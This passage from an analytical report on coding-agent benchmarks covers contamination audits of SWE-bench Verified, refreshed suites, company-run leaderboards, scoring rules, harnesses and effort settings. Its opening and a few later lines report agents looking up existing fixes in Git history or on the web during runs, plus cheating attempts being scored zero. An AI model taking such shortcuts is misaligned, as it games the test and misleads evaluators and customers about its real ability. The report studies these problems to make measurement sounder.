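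An agent can also find the solution during the run. If the builders of the duration-library task reset the files to the base commit but left the later commits in the Git history, an agent could display the fix with one command. Databricks, a data-software company, had this problem with tasks from its own code. An agent with web access can look up the original change. Such shortcuts change the rankings if one harness allows web search and another doesn't, or if one model is more likely to look for the solution. They leave traces in the run's log. According to Epoch AI, Cognition gives a score of zero to any FrontierCode 1.1 run that it flags for consulting a source containing the solution. The team behind SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that adds new tasks every month, turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex. The team couldn't turn it off in a third agent, Junie, so they checked its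 runs by hand.

Finally, a developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark's without using any of the benchmark's tasks themselves. This is a legitimate way to improve at that kind of work, but if some developers do much more of it than others, the benchmark's ranking can differ from the ranking on other work. The sign of this is a large gain on one benchmark and little or none on different coding tasks. Microsoft (2026) points out that once a benchmark influences which models people adopt, everyone optimises for it, and it becomes less representative.

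### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

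OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

- In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.
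- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a good solution that uses another name fails. Another task is based on a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs. The tests check all three fixes, including two that the description leaves out.

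OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, where faults are probably most common, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole suite. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, which make up 16.4% of the suite, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, or 475 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Either it guessed or remembered what the tests required, as the best model on SWE-bench Pro may have done, or some of the tasks are less broken than the reviewers thought.

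OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the suite. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. OpenAI's staff then read the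 examples the company published.

All three models reproduced parts of reference patches or the exact wording of problem descriptions. The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only a task's ID, the model returned details of the description, the new pattern that Django uses to check usernames, and the exact line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2's prompt included the requirement that Django not query the database when the username is missing, which almost gives away the fix. But the model also produced a check for a missing password, which is in the real patch but not the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 exactly quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The patch deletes those lines, so Opus may have memorized the older version of Astropy and inferred the rest from the prompt.

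OpenAI therefore has good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but much less evidence about how this affected the ranking. It says that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but not how many tasks each model could reproduce or how the models would rank without those tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI also did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, although it reported the same problem in its own model.

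The same test found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI then recommended, and no model recited a complete patch. But according to Ganhotra, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score because laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic reported in its notes on Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks flagged some tasks in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

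### Fixed, refreshed and held-back tasks

When a benchmark's tasks are fixed and public, its builders can check each one by hand, and anyone can compare a new model with one from a year ago. But the longer the tasks are public, the more likely their solutions are to end up in training data. Cognition avoids this by keeping FrontierCode's tasks private, and Pigott published only 24 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks.

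The cloud-computing company Nebius keeps adding tasks to SWE-rebench, a benchmark it introduced in a paper of the same name. Its software collects recent GitHub issues and their fixes, and by June 2026 the suite had 860 Python tasks, according to Andriushchenko (2026). The leaderboard flags results that include tasks older than the model's release. Every model runs five times in the same minimal harness with the same prompts. The site also lists a few complete products, such as Claude Code, for reference.

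Refreshing a suite also creates problems. The leaderboard for February 2026 covers only 57 tasks, and nobody has checked by hand that each one is solvable. The SWE-rebench team acknowledges that this may lower scores relative to SWE-bench Verified. One month's tasks may also be harder than the next month's. In February the team also removed a worked example from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit and began, for some tasks, to supply the names of functions that the tests call. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 51.7% in January to 65.3% in February, but because the tasks and the method had both changed, the rise isn't evidence that the model improved. Tasks also stop being fresh, since any model trained after February could have seen that month's fixes.

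### MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

In one widely reported case, fresh tasks seem to have revealed a gap between two models that were almost level on SWE-bench Verified. Aigazine's *Real-World Coding Performance Takes Center Stage* compares MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.2% and 80.8% on that benchmark. On SWE-rebench's January tasks, M2.5 scored 39.6% and Opus 51.7%.

The near tie on SWE-bench Verified holds up in other harnesses. MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes M2.5, reports that M2.5 scored 79.7% to Opus's 78.9% in Droid and 76.1% to 75.9% in OpenCode. SWE-bench's own team then ran both models in the same simple harness and got 75.8% for M2.5 and 75.6% for Opus (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

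The gap on fresh tasks is less certain, because the January comparison used only 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar. On February's 57 tasks, Opus came first with 65.3% and M2.5 came 23rd with 54.6%. SWE-rebench prints standard errors of 0.7 and 2.1 points for these scores, but they cover only variation between runs. By Wang's rule, which here covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness of a single run, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points in January and 6.5 in February, so neither month is enough on its own to establish a gap. Over both months, the average gap is 11.3 points with a standard error of about 4.8. Five runs per task would make that error somewhat smaller, so the gap is probably real.

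Eight models appear both in the SWE-bench team's top ten and on SWE-rebench's February leaderboard.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% | −23.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | −21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% | −10.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.4% | −8.4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% | −10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 60.0% | −12.8 |
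| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 58.5% | −12.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 60.9% | −9.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash and M2.5 tie for first place on SWE-bench Verified but are the bottom two on SWE-rebench. The other six models keep roughly the same order. Of the 24 pairs of models that do not tie on SWE-bench Verified, 14 change order on SWE-rebench, and 12 of those include Gemini 3 Flash or M2.5.

Contamination would produce this pattern if those two models memorized more of the old tasks than the others did. But nobody has shown that they did, and there are other explanations.

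The harness is one possible explanation for the gap. M2.5 might have needed more than the 80 steps that SWE-rebench allowed in January, but the gap only narrowed from 12.1 points to 10.7 after SWE-rebench removed the limit, so the limit was probably not the main cause. SWE-rebench still restricts every model to 128,000 tokens of context, and M2.5 may be less suited to the SWE-rebench harness than Opus is. Reasoning effort also differed for at least one model. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort on SWE-bench Verified and at medium on SWE-rebench.

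Difficulty is another possible explanation. Many of the tasks that models still fail on SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so the benchmark has little room to separate strong models. A harder suite could reveal an existing difference between M2.5 and Opus. This explanation works less well for the five models that scored below M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified but above it on SWE-rebench, though most of those gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

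Part of the 10.7-point gap also arises because M2.5 repeated its successes less often than Opus did. M2.5 solved 36 of the 57 February tasks at least once in five runs, and Opus solved 40. That difference accounts for 7 points, and the other 3.7 come from M2.5's lower consistency.

MiniMax trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 coding environments, but general practice at fixing GitHub issues should have helped on both suites. Practice on the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified would help mainly on that suite. Running both models in SWE-rebench's harness, on tasks from well before and well after their training, would best separate these explanations. A gap that appeared only on the newer tasks would suggest contamination.

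### Training for one kind of task

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether gains on SWE-bench carry over to other coding work. The team, mostly from the software company JetBrains, took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues and compared each with the model it was trained from.

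The new tasks came from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so any improvement in a model's work on such code had a good chance of showing up. In the generation task, the model writes the body of a method from its description. In the completion task, it finishes a half-written method. In the repair task, it uses an error report to find and fix a corrupted method. The team graded the 359 test cases with Django's own tests. It also used 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, a suite of competition-style programming tasks.

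Four of the seven models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 66.6% | 55.2% | 40.1% | 25.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2% | 66.6% | 48.8% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
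| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4% | 67.4% | 58.2% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

The training raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 27 to 33 points. All four models became slightly better at generation but worse at completion and repair. The drop in repair is surprising because repair resembles the bug fixing they were trained to do.

Across all seven models and the four other tests, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. This is weak evidence that the training does harm, because 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly almost one time in five. Shibaev and colleagues interpret the results as showing no general improvement and occasional losses. Some losses were large because the model no longer followed the required format. Format errors contributed, for example, to SWE-agent-LM-7B's fall from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation.

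The team also trained two Qwen models on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, but 13 of their 18 other scores fell. Training the 32B model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8.

A buyer who ranked these models by SWE-bench Verified would therefore choose badly for several other kinds of work. The study is less informative about the current leaders, because the models it tested are small and took each test only once. The Django tests also required a single answer without a harness, so a model that had learned to search a repository, run tests and correct itself could not use those skills. Large laboratories also train on a much wider range of tasks. Shibaev and colleagues expect benchmarks to separate strong models from weak ones on most tasks, and to fail mainly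 when the models' scores are close.

JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026) advises developers to treat each benchmark as a test of specific behaviour. That is more reasonable than Microsoft's claim that a score carries no information about a use the benchmark didn't test. If one model leads another by 40 points on bug fixing, there is good reason to expect it to do better on most other coding work too, though a two-point lead is too small to support that prediction.

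### Companies that rank their own models

Some of the most prominent coding benchmarks belong to companies whose own models are in the ranking. Such a company can gain an advantage without cheating, because it chooses the tasks, the harness, the competitors' settings and the date of each new version, and it can train its model on similar work.

Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, looks like a clear example. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer came third on Artificial Analysis's index of three benchmarks, scoring 63 behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. On Cursor's own CursorBench, Composer came first with 63.2%, ahead of Opus 4.7 at 61.6% and GPT-5.5 at 59.2%.

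But those two comparisons use different settings. The scores of 67 and 65 come from the rivals' highest or near-highest reasoning effort, whereas the CursorBench scores come from their defaults. At their highest effort on CursorBench, Opus scored 64.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%, which gives the same order as on the index, with Composer third. Composer also beat the rivals on the index when Artificial Analysis ran them at lower effort. So most of Composer's apparent advantage on its maker's benchmark comes from the settings. Composer was also first on one of the index's three components, a hard version of SWE-bench Pro.

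Cursor may still have some advantage on its own suite, because it trained Composer in a simulated copy of the harness that CursorBench uses, with matching tools. On the independent index, Composer also beat both rivals when they ran in Cursor's harness. This training is a real benefit to customers who work in Cursor, but it would not help a team that uses a different harness.

Cursor discloses that Grok 4.5 had a training-data advantage on CursorBench, so LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) does not treat that model's results as neutral evidence. Cursor also has a financial connection to Grok, because SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, obtained an option in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion. However, the ranking does not obviously favour Grok. On version 4.0 in November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 60.0% and Grok 4.7 had 46.3%. LLMReference also notes that outsiders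 cannot reproduce any of these scores, and that Cursor attributes part of Fable 5.2's result to improvements in Cursor's prompts and harness. Comparing that result with an older model's is therefore risky, even on the same version of the suite.

Cognition's SWE-2, announced in September, fell well behind the leaders a month later on FrontierCode 2.0. Kimi K3 fell similarly, which suggests that Cognition had not trained SWE-2 narrowly for the first version, and Cognition published the unflattering result itself. But a company that chose SWE-2 in September would have relied on a comparison that Cognition soon replaced. Looking up the score elsewhere wouldn't have helped, because Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition.

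The large labs give outsiders even less information. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement includes an internal coding benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks.

There are good reasons to take company benchmarks seriously. Cursor can see what developers ask its agent to do, and Cognition can pay maintainers to spend days on a single task. Few academic groups could do either. Both companies have published a good deal about their methods, and both rank competitors' models first. They also use these benchmarks to guide their own development, so inflated scores for their own models would mislead them as well as their customers.

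The conflict of interest matters most for the owner's own model and any model in which the owner has a stake. Cursor has little reason to favour Google over Anthropic, so CursorBench is more trustworthy for comparing Gemini with Claude than for comparing either with Cursor's own Composer. Suites run by someone else are better evidence about Composer or SWE-2.

### Publishing the audit trail

Ganhotra's proposed audit trail would apply to both company and public benchmarks, and would include what the operators did to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI could have published a list of the 82 faulty tasks and the tasks each model could recite. Anyone with task-by-task results could then have removed those tasks and checked whether the ranking changed.

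The most useful addition to benchmark results would be a count of each agent's runs that were flagged for finding existing solutions. When a company tests its own model, the most useful addition would be a statement of whether the training data came from the same source as the benchmark's tasks. Cursor's note on Grok 4.5 is a start, but it would be more useful if it included an estimate of how many points the advantage was worth.

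Private suites are harder to audit because publishing the tasks would expose them to future training. Pigott's approach partly solves this, since outsiders can inspect the environments, graders and results for the 24 public tasks and compare the ranking on those tasks with the ranking on all 100. But a score on 24 tasks can have a standard error of about 10 points, so this comparison would reveal only a large discrepancy. An outside auditor with access to the other 76 tasks could check much more without making them public.

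## How scoring rules, harnesses and effort settings change the order

Two leaderboards can rank the same agents differently even when both use sound tasks, a fair grader and uncontaminated models. The order can depend on how each leaderboard combines hundreds of task results into one number, which harness it runs each model in and how much reasoning it allows.

### Two ways to score faster code

GSO and SWE-fficiency both measure how well agents can make real projects run faster. A patch might double a program's speed or improve it by 3%, so each suite needs a rule for turning speedups into a score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, a July 2026 audit by researchers in Singapore and Shanghai, compared the eight submissions on both leaderboards. All eight use the OpenHands harness, so they differ mainly in the model.

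GSO counts successes. A patch succeeds if it is correct and makes the program at least as fast as the reference patch does:

GSO score = 100 × successes / number of tasks

A correct patch that falls just short of the reference speed earns nothing. With 102 tasks, each success is worth 0.98 points.

SWE-fficiency gives credit for smaller gains. It divides the agent's speedup on each task by the reference patch's speedup to get a speedup ratio, SR. If the reference patch makes a program four times as fast and the agent's patch makes it twice as fast, SR is 0.5. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratios over N tasks:

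SWE-fficiency score = N / Σ(1/SR)

Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18 (1) | 0.1553 (3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45 (2) | 0.1482 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47 (3) | 0.2250 (1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63 (4) | 0.1024 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71 (5) | 0.1162 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80 (6) | 0.1056 (6) |
| GPT-5 | 6.86 (7) | 0.1571 (2) |
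| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92 (8) | 0.0313 (8) |

GPT-5 came seventh on GSO, where it matched the reference on only seven tasks, but second on SWE-fficiency. It appears in five of the nine reversed pairs.

The harmonic mean explains part of this. Each task adds 1/SR to the sum in the denominator, and a larger sum means a lower score. A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1. Beating the reference can reduce that amount by at most 1, but falling short can increase it by much more. A ratio of 0.5 adds 2, a ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and a ratio at the floor adds 1,000, about twice as much as matching the reference on all 498 tasks.

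An agent can get a very low ratio without making anything slower, because SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as no change to the program. If the reference patch made the program 500 times as fast, a failed patch has a ratio of 1/500 and adds 500 to the sum. The same failure adds only 2 if the reference patch doubled the speed.

As a result, each submission's ten worst tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. One task with a ratio of 0.00134 carries a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score. If Opus 4.5 had matched the reference on that task, it would have scored about 0.34 instead of 0.225. GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.6 is even more fragile. The inverse ratios sum to about 3,170 for GPT-5 and 3,207 for Opus 4.6, and a single task with a ratio of 0.027 would add about 37, which is the whole difference.

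### A three-task example

Two hypothetical agents, Curlew and Teal, each try to speed up three programs. Curlew achieves twice the reference patch's speedup on the first two tasks. On the third, the reference patch makes the program 20 times as fast and Curlew's patch fails, so its speedup is scored as 1/20 of the reference's.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | GSO's rule | SWE-fficiency's rule |
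|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curlew | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 67% | 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 20) = 0.14 |
| Teal | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% | 3/(1 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 0.86 |

Curlew wins under GSO's rule and Teal wins under SWE-fficiency's. Curlew's one failure supplies 20 of the 21 units in its sum.

Either rule can be right, depending on what a team needs. Suppose the three programs run one after another, and each takes a second with its reference patch. Together they would take 21 seconds with Curlew's patches and 3.5 seconds with Teal's, so a team that needs all three to finish quickly should prefer Teal. Curlew is the better choice for a team that wants to know how often an agent can replace an expert and has an expert to handle the failures.

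### Applying each rule to the other suite

The researchers also rescored the real submissions under GSO's rule. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 then rank first and second on SWE-fficiency, beating the reference on 259 and 258 of the 498 tasks. GPT-5 drops to fourth with 228, and Opus 4.5, the official leader, drops to fifth with 212. Spearman's correlation with the GSO ranking rises from 0.45 to 0.76, and reversed pairs fall from nine to six. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, and the rest comes from the tasks and chance.

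Using the harmonic mean on both suites has the opposite effect, lowering the correlation to 0.24 and raising the number of reversed pairs to 11. The harmonic mean is more likely making each ranking depend on a few bad failures, which differ from suite to suite, than measuring a stable ability that GSO's rule misses. Measuring such an ability should have made the two suites agree better. With only eight submissions, though, the difference between 0.45 and 0.24 is weak evidence.

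The researchers then raised SWE-fficiency's floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight submissions changed rank. Opus 4.6 moved up to first and GPT-5.2 to second, while Opus 4.5 fell to third and GPT-5 to fifth. In the three-task example, the same change would raise Curlew's score to 1.0 and put it ahead of Teal. The researchers consider a heavy penalty for bad failures reasonable and don't recommend 0.5 as the correct floor, but they object that readers can't tell from the score whether an agent is weak in general or did very badly on ten tasks.

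GSO's rule has a different weakness, because a tiny change in speed can turn a success into a failure. Across three runs of the reference patches on each of four kinds of Google Cloud machine, the measured change in running time on a typical GSO task had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. A patch about as fast as the reference could therefore succeed on one machine and fail on another. Only 39 of the 102 reference patches met GSO's own requirements for a valid task in all 12 runs.

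Neither rule helps a team that plans to run several agents and keep the best patch. The audit found 450 tasks across the two suites whose reference patches were reliably faster. On 384 of them, or 85%, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference. The best single submission in the table above did so on 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks. The best second agent for such a team is the one that succeeds on the most tasks that the first fails, and it may rank well below second place.

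### Partial credit and pass rate

FrontierCode also gives partial credit, but only to patches that clear every blocker. These patches score between 70% and 100%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. An agent that clears the blockers on half its attempts and averages 75% on those would score 37.5%. Another that clears them on 45% of attempts but averages 95% on those would score 42.8% and rank higher.

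If an agent's score is S, its pass rate is at least S and, because of the 70% minimum, at most S/0.7. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, so between 45.5% and 65% of its attempts cleared the blockers. GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, which puts its pass rate between 42.8% and 61.1%, so either model could have the higher pass rate. Opus 5.5 certainly passes more often than Grok 4.7, which scores 28.6% and so passes at most 40.9% of the time. Cognition publishes pass rates separately, but Epoch AI shows only the rubric score for version 1.1.

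Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both pass rates and partial-credit scores. It covers 122 professional tasks from many industries, so it is only partly about coding. Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of the tasks and Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task, but Astra has the higher partial-credit score, 73.1% to 71.6%. Among the top six models, partial credit reverses one other pair, GPT-6.1 Terra and Hunyuan Hy4, which are also one task apart. On this benchmark, the choice between the two measures changes the order only of models that are nearly level.

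The pass rate suits a team that either merges a patch or throws it away. Partial credit is more useful to a team whose reviewers tidy up acceptable patches, because it reflects how much tidying the patches need.

Leaderboards also need a rule for attempts that produce no patch. Some coding benchmarks include security work, which models often refuse to do and providers often block. If a provider blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times, then scores it zero if it is still blocked. A model with 2% of its attempts blocked can lose up to two points, enough to change its rank when scores are close. If the agent switches to another model that finishes the task, the result counts as usual, so part of a model's score can come from a different model.

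### What goes into a composite index

A composite index averages several benchmarks, so its ranking also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index gives equal weight to FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which agents answer questions about a repository's code. The index has had eight versions since May 2026.

| Version | Began | Main changes |
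|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | A hard version of SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaces SWE-bench Pro |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | July | SWE-Atlas-QnA changes from partial credit to pass or fail |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaces 2.0, and cheating attempts score zero |
| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces 2.1, and DeepSWE moves to version 1.1 |
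| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaces DeepSWE, and SWE-Atlas-QnA gets a new judge |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 replaces 1.1, and Terminal-Bench moves to version 4.1 |

The version history doesn't give the rankings before and after each change, but scores on the separate benchmarks give some idea of the effect. On version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 67 to 65, or about six points summed over the three benchmarks. DeepSWE then replaced SWE-bench Pro, and GPT-5.5 led by 16 points on DeepSWE's launch leaderboard. Opus 4.7 would have stayed first on the index only if it had trailed GPT-5.5 by at least ten points on SWE-bench Pro. The change therefore probably put GPT-5.5 first, assuming that Artificial Analysis's own DeepSWE runs gave similar results.

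The scores for seven models in Cognition's SWE-2 announcement allow a better estimate of the effect of the autumn changes. The table below averages each model's scores on the two benchmarks that changed. These averages are not the models' actual index scores, because they leave out SWE-Atlas-QnA, which Cognition's table did not include.

| Model | DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4 |
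|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 (2) | 66.0 (1) | 55.6 (1) |
| Fable 5.1 | 79.4 (4) | 61.6 (2) | 53.4 (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.8 (3) | 55.0 (3) | 42.4 (3) |
| SWE-2 | 82.9 (1) | 50.2 (4) | 38.7 (4) |
| Kimi K3 | 78.4 (5) | 45.0 (5) | 32.9 (6) |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.0 (6) | 43.9 (6) | 34.2 (5) |
| SWE-1.7 | 59.6 (7) | 22.7 (7) | 24.8 (7) |

Changing the Terminal-Bench version in September reversed the order of four of the 21 model pairs and moved SWE-2 from first to fourth. Replacing DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October reversed only one pair, even though the two benchmarks, taken alone, rank six pairs differently.

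This is because equal weights don't give benchmarks equal influence. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the top six models are within 4.5 points of one another, so it does little to separate them in an average. On Terminal-Bench 4 they are spread over 37.6 points, compared with 6.7 on DeepSWE and 9.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. The middle column has exactly the same order as Terminal-Bench 4 alone, so including DeepSWE doesn't change the ranking. An index can avoid this by dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation before averaging, but the result then depends on which models are in the comparison.

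Weighting the benchmarks equally also makes each of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks count twice as much as each of FrontierCode's 132. A team that rarely gives its agents terminal work has no reason to weight the tasks this way.

Averaging reduces the effect of chance. By the standard error formula, each of the three benchmarks' scores could be off by 4 to 6 points, but their average by at most about 3. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* recommends reading the index together with the separate scores, since two agents with similar totals can have different strengths. A team can also use the separate scores to compute an average with its own weights.

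### One harness for all, or each maker's own

The benchmark's operator must also decide which harness each model runs in, and common leaderboards do this differently.

| Leaderboard | Harness | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | The benchmark's own minimal harness | Maximum |
| CursorBench | Cursor's | A separate entry for each setting |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent or Devin, depending on the model | Each model's best setting |
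| Coding Agent Index | Varies, with the harness named in each entry | A separate entry for each setting |
| Terminal-Bench | Varies, with the harness named in each entry | Sometimes the harness decides |

Evaluators can't always match effort settings on Terminal-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* page, some harnesses set a fixed effort level or adjust it themselves in a way that evaluators can't correct or even see.

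The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested how the harness affects scores on SWE-bench Pro. It ran five models in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line, and ran the three OpenAI models again in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The last column shows the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for their own models.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Reported by its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
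| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | | 51.6% |

Five of the ten model pairs change order between the shared harness and the makers' figures, and all five consist of a Claude model and a GPT model. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.3 in the makers' reports. With 731 tasks, each gap has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. GPT-5.4 mini and nano also switch places between Terminus-2 and Codex, but the gaps are only 0.9 and 1.4 points and could easily be noise.

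The harness accounts for most of the gap between CAIS's and OpenAI's scores for the smaller models. Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex raises nano's score by 14.7 points, mini's by 12.4 and GPT-5.4's by only 4.2. The remaining gaps of 0.3 to 3.7 points must have other causes. One may be that CAIS hid the repositories' Git history and blocked GitHub, so agents could not look up the original fixes there. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 is lower than CAIS's, so a maker's reported score isn't always the highest.

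The choice of harness could easily change which model a team buys. Nano is 13 points behind GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, where it looks like a poor substitute, but less than three points behind in Codex. The shared-harness result would mislead a team that uses Codex and wants a cheaper model, even though every model ran under the same conditions.

Running every model in the same harness is better for comparing the models themselves, for example when a company is building its own harness and needs to choose a model for it. The results hold best for harnesses similar to the one tested. A shared harness can still favor some models, since a model may have had much more training with one set of tools than with another. Running each model in its maker's harness is better for choosing a finished product. It can't separate the model's effect from the harness's, but someone who buys both together may not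 care.

The two designs can produce different winners. Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those two models ran in their makers' harnesses. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer ranked ahead of both when they ran in Cursor's harness.

Measuring a harness's effect requires keeping the model the same. Artificial Analysis does this by running two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, at maximum effort in a range of harnesses. *Does your harness*, from the Belgian research institute imec, makes a similar comparison with two open models on 64 coding tasks, and counts the tokens each harness uses as well as the tasks it solves. With 64 tasks, a gap in accuracy would usually have to be about 12 points to be clearly more than chance.

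### Reporting each model at its best effort

For FrontierCode, Cognition runs each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reports the level with the highest score. This prevents a badly chosen setting from lowering a model's rank. It also gives a small advantage to models with more settings, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Suppose a model has five equally good settings, and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points from run-to-run variation, about what five runs of 100 tasks might give. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.6 points above the model's true level. With three settings the excess is 1.2 points, and with six it is 1.8. On CursorBench, the number of settings ranges from three for Gemini 4 Carbon to six for Muse Spark 1.3. If FrontierCode has a similar range, models with more settings gain at most about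 0.6 points over those with fewer. That wouldn't affect most of the ranking, but it might change the order of Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, which were all within 0.6 points of one another on version 1.1. Cognition could remove the bias by choosing each model's setting on half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

Higher effort can lower a model's score, as it did for Claude Opus 5 on FrontierCode, which penalises changes that nobody asked for. Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of the benchmark's developers, told The Decoder that this was expected because Opus 5 at high effort tends to rewrite code around the part it was asked to fix (*Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*). On one task, it changed a single character at its lowest setting but refactored all the surrounding code at "xhigh".

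High effort did not hurt Opus 5 in the same way on CursorBench, which grades correctness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that at maximum effort the model came within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5's best score on version 3.2. So a model's best effort setting on one benchmark may be a bad choice for another benchmark or for a team's own work. A team that relies on a model's FrontierCode rank but runs the model at maximum effort may get noticeably worse patches than the rank suggests.

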